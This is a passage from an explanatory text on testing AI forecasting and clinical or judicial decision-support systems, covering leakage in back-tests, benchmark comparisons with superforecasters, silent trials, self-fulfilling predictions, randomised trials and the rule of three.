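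Neither paper recommends misleading people. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead and say the method is not ready for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proposes keeping the accurate probability available and labelling any altered version as a teaching aid. Fregosi and colleagues add that in high-stakes work, misleading confidence could make people too ready both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice.

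Another reason for caution is that users have different costs, and therefore different thresholds, and a distortion that helps at one threshold can do harm at another. Exaggeration with a and b equal to 1 would turn a 10% risk of deterioration into 3.9%, so the cautious adviser, with her 5% threshold, would send that patient home instead of admitting him. A cautious display that halves the log-odds would turn the low band's 2.7% into 14%. She would then admit all 1,000 patients, and her total cost would rise from 560 units to 900. Her colleague with the 17% threshold would make the same decisions as before in both cases.

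Exaggeration may also stop working once people have seen enough results. Participants in *Learning to Trust* started discounting an overconfident AI within 50 trials. A doctor who discovers that a supplier deliberately inflated the figures might discount them by more than the supplier added.

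## Testing predictions on past cases, open questions and silent trials

The Brier score and net benefit mean little if the system already had access to the outcomes. Past cases are the quickest test, but their outcomes can leak to the system in several ways. Questions about the future are a stronger test because nobody knows the answers yet, but the tester has to wait for them. For a hospital, the strongest test of accuracy is a silent trial, in which the system makes predictions about the hospital's own patients as they arrive, but their doctors don't see the predictions.

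### Past cases

Back-testing means having a system predict past events using only the information available beforehand. The hospital could give the system last year's records as they stood when each patient was in the emergency department. Researchers call it leakage when a record also includes information from later. For example, if the record showed an antibiotic that a doctor ordered later because the patient was getting worse, the system could detect the doctor's reaction instead of predicting the deterioration.

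Developers usually test a system on cases they kept out of training. If they choose these cases at random, the test patients come from the same months, wards and machines as the training patients, so the test cannot show how well the system works when any of these change. Splitting by date, for example training on patients up to 2024 and testing on those from 2025, is closer to real use. Testing at a different site, known as external validation, can show whether the system has learned about an illness or about one hospital's practices.

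Splitting past cases by date is hard with language models, because they learn from text that may describe the outcome. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which the model should know nothing, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that this date is not a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody adds later news to its instructions.

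Search can leak answers too. A tester can limit a search engine to pages from before a certain date, but the engine may have the dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, among pages from January to September 2024, and found one that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Later events can also affect how the engine ranks correctly dated pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

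Even the choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is already settled can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another needed no forecasting for this reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions written from old news can also give away the answer. One asked whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On a set of such questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

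### Measuring how much leakage helps

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the tester suspects that it memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this kind of check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four did significantly better on the older questions. Models know more about the period just after their cutoff than about later months, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. Leakage can also be present when scores before and after the cutoff are equal. Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from this difference in knowledge, however many questions there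 are.

A little leakage can help a lot. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

forecast with leakage = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The squared error is then multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, if a model without leakage would have given 40% to an event that happened, its error would be 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

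To test this on real questions, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. They randomly varied the number of documents per question. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The benefit was greatest on the questions that the copy trained without outcomes had got most wrong, so leakage can inflate a model's score most on the questions it is worst at predicting.

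Measuring leakage in a model already on the market requires an outside reference. One option is another model that cannot have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes stale in a similar way. Another is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since stale knowledge alone would lower performance gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The actual inflation of the scores is uncertain, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true inflation in the experiment with planted answers. They also compared five models with GPT-5 and found no significant leakage, but that comparison could have missed any effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Turtel and colleagues improved their forecasting model's Brier score by only about 0.02 through training, so leakage too small for this method to detect could still affect scores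 more than real progress does.

### Questions that are still open

If a system forecasts an event before it happens, the outcome cannot be in its training data or in any page it finds. The tester records the forecast, waits and scores it.

The obvious drawback is having to wait for outcomes. A hospital learns within days whether a patient deteriorated, but a question about 2030 may not resolve until the system has been replaced several times. Testers therefore favour questions that resolve soon, and the answers to many of these are already nearly certain, so a very low Brier score on them may require little skill.

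Competitions can also reward gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% to each question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who treats one candidate as certain to win scores either 0 or 1. That is worse on average (0.50), but it gives an even chance of coming top.

ForecastBench is a public benchmark of open questions. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 36%. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people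 with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore could not rule out equal accuracy, but this does not show that accuracy was equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

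Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the comparison was unfair, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters had made their predictions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems kept improving. They had also answered different questions from the newer systems, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

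### Comparing forecasts with the market price

Good Judgment also raised the possibility that models copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. A model could therefore score well on market questions by repeating the price instead of making its own forecast.

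In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by just submitting that price. The maximum score is 100, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
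| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the benchmark's own models did barely better than always answering 50%. They did much better with the price, but would have scored even higher by copying it exactly. These models lack the search and other tools that competitors such as Cassi use, so the table does not show how well Cassi's system would do without the price.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters individually. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus says the comparison is with the price forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). The result is therefore good evidence that few forecasters beat a current market price, but some may have improved on the older price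 they saw.

Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for leading the same benchmark. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on the market.

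A hospital should use the same kind of baseline. If the records it gives an AI system include a nurse's estimate of each patient's risk, the hospital should compare the system's predictions with that estimate, because the system could beat the base rate just by repeating what the nurse wrote.

### People and AI systems on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids using an old human baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same open questions as AI systems in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, using a score on which zero would be a tie.

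| Season | AI team's points per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals led by 0.26 points in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but that lead had almost disappeared by 2026.

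The near-tie applies only to a team of the best systems. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Still, the best AI forecasting systems have now come close to the best people in two quite different tests. Both tests mostly use questions about public events that resolve fairly soon, so they are weak evidence about how well AI systems can predict events decades away or which patients will deteriorate.

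### Questions that will not resolve in time

Suppose the hospital asks an AI system whether it will need a second intensive care unit by 2035. The hospital has to plan before it can score the forecast, but it can ask the system several related questions in separate conversations and check whether the answers are consistent.

| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 30% that it will need the unit, 50% that it will not |
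| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% that it will need the unit by 2035, 20% by 2040 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 30% that it will need the unit, 50% that it gets funding if so, 25% for both |

The probabilities in the top row add up to 80% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. Raising them to 40% and 60% would reduce the sum of their squared errors by 0.02 whether or not the hospital turns out to need the unit, so the hospital can be sure of the mistake in 2026.

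But the corrected answers could be wrong too. If the true chance of an event is 5%, a system that answers 40% for the event and 60% for its opposite passes the check, but both answers are off by 35 points. The inconsistent answer of 30% was closer to the truth. A system that answers 50% to every question and its opposite always passes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure an inconsistency by how much somebody could be certain to win by betting against the forecasts. If a system gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the measure is

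inconsistency = −2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This score is zero when p and q add up to 100%. The same gap from 100% gives a higher score when a probability is near 0 or 100%. Answers of 1% and 89% score more than five times as high as answers of 50% and 40%, although both pairs add up to 90%. That suits a hospital with a 5% threshold, where small errors in low probabilities matter most.

They counted a pair as failing if its two answers were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models in 2024, failed on 58% of the pairs of opposites and 56% of the pairs that asked the same question in different words. More recent models are probably more consistent, since Yamin and colleagues found frontier models more coherent than small ones when choosing actions.

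Consistency on some checks was related to accuracy. For the rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The study included only a few models, and part of the relationship may arise because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

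Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate about actual outcomes. A hospital could use consistency checks to reject a system for long-range planning, but passing them would not be a good reason to trust one.

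### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the system to its live records, and the system makes a prediction for each new patient. The software stores the prediction where the doctors cannot see it, and they treat the patient as usual. Later, researchers compare the stored predictions with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a trial at a children's hospital, where a system predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months.

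Hiding the output from doctors during a silent trial protects patients from an untested system and prevents its warnings from changing the outcomes used to test it. If doctors saw a warning and treated the patient in time, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm. But the outcomes still depend on the care patients received, so a silent trial cannot show what would have happened if doctors had acted differently.

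Live patients often differ from past ones. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that 20.3% of the cases in its test on past data deteriorated, compared with 10.1% when the researchers ran a version silently in 2020. If only that rate had changed, a patient with a stated risk of 10% would have had an actual risk of about 4.7%, which would change the decision at a hospital with a 5% threshold.

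A silent trial can also reveal faults unrelated to the patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

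The new patients were younger and differed in which side was affected, but giving the system each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers had found this fix using the same images, so they needed other images to confirm it. They retrained the system on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. At the chosen threshold, the system caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 54% of the rest.

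A random split of the original data could not have exposed this fault, because all of those images had the same format. Yet *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials have received less attention than either system development or formal clinical trials.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction system from Epic, a supplier of medical records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 cases and found an average of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range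 from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as evidence. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well without providing new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, at least as good overall as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The hospitals also kept the old version running silently, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. The new version did better at all four.

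How researchers score repeated predictions affects the result. The new version updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues got the figures of 0.82 to 0.92 by counting each visit once. When they instead judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86. A hospital deciding whether to act on the latest alert should look at the lower figures.

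The hospitals also needed different thresholds, despite good AUROCs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to act on scores of 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need to act only on scores of 37 or more. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would have fewer false alarms but would catch less than 60% of cases.

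## Testing whether following the recommendations improves outcomes

A silent trial can show that an AI system predicts well, but not that patients do better when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose two men each have a 40% risk of serious harm if the hospital sends them home. Admission would lower the first man's risk to 10% but wouldn't change the second man's, because his illness has no treatment. If a system predicts both risks correctly and recommends admitting both men, its advice helps only the first.

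A recommendation therefore depends on what would happen under each action, but the hospital sees only the result of the action it chose. Comparing patients who received different treatment does not supply the missing result, because doctors had reasons for treating them differently. If admission halved the risk of serious harm for every kind of patient last year, but doctors admitted mainly the sickest, admitted patients could still have suffered serious harm more often than the others.

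| Patients | Action | Number | Seriously harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | Admitted | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Severely ill | Sent home | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Mildly ill | Admitted | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Mildly ill | Sent home | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Overall, 34 of the 240 admitted patients came to harm (14%), compared with 52 of the 760 sent home (7%). If the records did not show how ill each patient was, an AI system trained on them would predict a 14% risk of harm for admission and 7% for discharge. Both predictions would be perfectly calibrated under last year's practice. But if the hospital chose the action with the lower predicted risk, it would send everyone home, and the number harmed would rise from 86 to 120.

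### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions make the outcome impossible to observe. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court learns what a defendant would do after release only if it releases her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the main difficulty in evaluating advice to judges.

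Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who seem to have a stable home, and police later rearrest 6 of them (10%). Of the 40 she detains, 16 would have been rearrested if released. A system trained on the released defendants' outcomes would give all 100 a 10% risk, but the true figure is 22%. A test on past cases would not reveal the error, because the test data would also lack outcomes for the detained defendants. The court would discover it only after using the system to release people whom the judge would have detained.

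### Self-fulfilling predictions

Once doctors start using a system, their decisions affect the outcomes that testers use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) imagines a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only patients with a good predicted chance. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the wrong patients.

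Some illustrative numbers show what happens to the model's performance:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months if all are treated | Alive if the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because more of the patients predicted to do poorly now die. Doctors sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

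A model's AUROC can also fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose doctors give a drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and it lowers their risk to that of other patients. The model's AUROC would fall to 0.5. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, more patients would have heart attacks.

Checking calibration would at least show that something had changed, because the radiotherapy model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the doctors have either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where that makes no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

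That conclusion is too strong for a system that predicts deterioration. Admission may limit the harm from deterioration without preventing it, so the system could stay perfectly calibrated and still save lives. The conclusion holds when the model predicts the outcome that the treatment is meant to change. The proofs also cover only situations in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

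### Forecasting the result of each option

Some people propose having AI systems forecast the result of each option before a company or government chooses between them. The idea builds on decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In his standard example, traders bet on a company's share price if the board fires the chief executive, and separately on the price if it keeps her. The board can compare the two forecasts before it decides, and the organisers then cancel the bets on the option it rejects.

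These forecasts can be correct and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the company may have a hidden scandal, and the board is much more likely to fire the chief executive if it finds one.

| | Chance | Chance that the board fires her | Share price if fired | Share price if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 20% | 90% | £60 | £50 |
| No scandal | 80% | 10% | £105 | £100 |

Firing her raises the price whether or not there was a scandal. But if the board fires her, there probably was one, so the correct forecast is about £74 if it fires her and £99 if it keeps her. A board that followed these forecasts would keep her. The board needs forecasts of the average price if it fired her regardless of what it found, which is £96, and if it kept her regardless, which is £90.

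An AI forecaster would have the same problem, because the correct answer to "What will happen if we fire her?" is £74. The bias disappears if the forecaster knows everything the board will know when it decides. Otherwise, someone could ask the AI what would happen if the board fired her whether or not it had a reason to. That answer would be hard to check, because boards rarely fire people without a reason.

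One solution is for an organisation to decide a small share of cases at random, such as 5%, and score only the forecasts for those cases, because a random choice doesn't depend on the circumstances. If it otherwise always chose the better option, it would take the worse one in 2.5% of all cases. A decision market could cancel all bets on the other 95%, though traders would then need larger stakes to make their research worthwhile.

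Testing whether the forecasts are good with a lottery requires many similar decisions. In the hospital example, admitting everyone would lead to serious harm for 6% of patients, compared with 12% if everyone were sent home. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 350 patients randomly assigned to each action. If the lottery randomized 5% of decisions, that would take about 14,000 patients. The hospital also could not randomly assign patients who clearly need a bed, so the lottery would cover only close calls and provide little evidence about other patients.

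### Estimating a new policy from past decisions

Past decisions already vary, even without a lottery, because doctors sometimes treat similar patients differently. Inverse-probability weighting uses this variation to estimate the results of a policy that nobody has tried. The analyst keeps the past patients who received the treatment that the new policy would have given them. Each one then counts as more than one patient, to stand in for similar patients who were treated differently:

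weight = 1 / probability that a patient like this received that treatment

Suppose an AI system recommends admitting all severely ill patients and sending all mildly ill ones home. Last year, doctors admitted 80% of the severely ill patients and sent 90% of the mildly ill ones home.

| Past patients who match the policy | Seriously harmed | Weight | Estimated number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, admitted | 32 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 40 |
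| Mildly ill, sent home | 36 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 40 |

The estimate is 80 patients harmed, compared with 86 last year. For a policy of sending everyone home, each severely ill patient whom doctors sent home has a weight of 5, and the estimate is 16 × 5 + 36 × 1.11 = 120 patients harmed. This estimate is correct and very different from the 7% that a simple comparison suggested.

The method fails if doctors never tried the action. If they had admitted all 200 severely ill patients, the records would contain no outcomes for such patients sent home, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The method is also unreliable if doctors rarely tried the action. If they had sent home only two of the 200, each would have a weight of 100, and the estimate for this group would be 0, 100 or 200 patients harmed, depending on whether neither, one or both of the two were harmed.

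The records must also contain the reasons for the doctors' decisions. If doctors sent home the severely ill patients who looked strongest, and nobody wrote down how they looked, the weighted estimate would make going home seem safer than it is. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) handled this problem unusually well in *Triage Score*, a study of bail decisions in Utah. Judges there decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the material the judges had seen, including police officers' written accounts of the arrests. They also combined the weights with a model that predicted each outcome, using the weighted cases to correct the model's errors.

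### Randomised trials of pretrial risk scores

Random assignment removes the need to know why people decided as they did. The hospital could randomly choose which doctors see the AI system's predictions, then compare the total harm and the number of needless admissions in the two groups. It would have to follow up all patients in the same way, since staff notice more problems in patients on a ward than in patients at home. Ideally, a trial would include a third group in which the AI decides alone, but law or ethics often rules this out.

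In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the hearings in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age, charges and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It comes with a recommendation either to release the defendant without payment or to require cash bail.

Such a trial can measure changes in the judge's mistakes despite selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 700 without bail, and 560 of them commit no new crime. With it, she releases 720, and 570 commit no new crime. Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would commit no new crime if released, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. So the score must have prevented about 10 needless bail decisions. The number of released defendants who committed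 a crime rose from 140 to 150, so the total number of mistakes stayed about the same.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in the trial's interim data. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when she saw it and 69.9% when she didn't, but her error rate did not change significantly. The researchers also calculated a range for how the PSA would have done alone, and found that it would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did. They varied how bad a needless bail decision was from a hundredth to 100 times as bad as a wrong release, and never found the PSA alone preferable. Llama 3, an older open language model, also did worse than the judge.

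The full trial found that the PSA changed decisions but had little effect on what defendants did. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of defendants committed a new offence when the PSA was available and 27% when it was not. Among defendants with the second-highest risk score for new crime, 45% were released without bail with the PSA and 58% without it.

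Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well, and bail rarely changed what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it. If the PSA changed 13% of decisions and 5% of those defendants responded to bail, it would change the behaviour of fewer than one defendant in 100. Even perfect predictions would have helped little, because bail changed the behaviour of so few defendants.

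Another possible reason is that the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so what she learned from it may have influenced her other decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors have the system, so that all of a doctor's patients are in the same group. This reduces the problem but usually requires more patients.

The latest results come from the Utah study, a randomised trial with 9,855 cases. Judges there were harsher than the PSA, whereas in Wisconsin the PSA had tended to be harsher. The Utah judges required bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they weren't shown the PSA, and in 46.1% when they were. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful bail and new crimes are, so Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of values for the two harms. Showing judges the PSA tended to be better when the harm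 from bail was set high, but for other combinations the result could be different or unclear.

Imai and colleagues also propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which account for what would happen under each decision. A risk score cannot show whether bail would stop a defendant from committing a crime or whether the defendant would commit it anyway. They have not yet built a triage score for courts to use. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

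### Trials in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial measured interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds. This measure is closer to women's health than accuracy on old images is. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89), but they report this difference without a statistical test.

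The trial also found 29% more cancers at screening with AI support. The published figures imply about 338 cancers against 262, or 76 more, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but other women may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show how many women are in each group.

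The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the British health service is recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will run for three years and cost £10 million. Even EDITH may be too small to settle whether AI support reduces interval cancers, the question MASAI left open. If the true reduction were 12%, a trial with 350,000 women in each group would have only about a 58% chance of detecting it.

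An AI prediction can also prompt a different action. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports results from the ScreenTrustMRI trial on women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This result is more useful for a recommendation than the AI's AUROC because it compares two actions for women with similar predictions. It measures the benefit of the scan only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

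### Whether people and AI do better together

Laboratory tasks and written cases make it easy to test the AI alone, since no patient or defendant is at risk. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

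The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the people by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The experiments mostly used classifiers, and their results varied enormously, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system today. But as AI systems improve, they will more often be better than the people they work with, and adding a person may then make decisions worse.

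The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions in which people learned the outcomes.

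| What participants received | Combination compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| No outcomes | −0.17 |
| Outcomes | +0.12 |
| AI explanations but no outcomes | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and outcomes | +0.30 |

Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But the 95% interval for the +0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study randomly varied whether people learned the outcomes. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that do.

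Trials with language models have since tested doctors on written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a custom version of GPT each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

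| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors. In the other trial, the structured discussion helped, and the AI alone did not score significantly higher than the clinicians who used it. The way people work with an AI system may therefore matter as much as whether they have one, though the two trials used different cases and versions of GPT.

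The benefit also depends on the task and the quality of the advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

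All of these trials scored answers about written cases. In an emergency department, two extra minutes per patient would lengthen the queue, and a better answer would help the patient only if the treatment worked. Outcomes in a trial with real patients would reflect both the added delay and whether the treatment worked.

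## How much testing a high-stakes use requires

A system that improves outcomes on average may still fail disastrously once in several thousand cases, and a randomised trial with a few hundred patients would probably not include such a failure. The worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be, and the more cases a hospital needs to test to check that it is rare enough.

Suppose that following the AI gains 1 unit in each case where it works and costs 10,000 units in each case where it fails. If p is the failure rate, following the AI is worthwhile on average when

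(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10,000

so p must be below about 1 in 10,000. This is the break-even failure rate. The hospital's three-band system saves 0.34 units per patient compared with admitting everyone, so a rare extra failure that cost 3,400 units would have the same break-even rate.

### The rule of three

If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

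e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

For a break-even failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs enough cases that a system failing at the break-even rate would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. For n cases and a failure rate of p, that means e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, so np is about 4.74 and the test needs about 47,400 cases.

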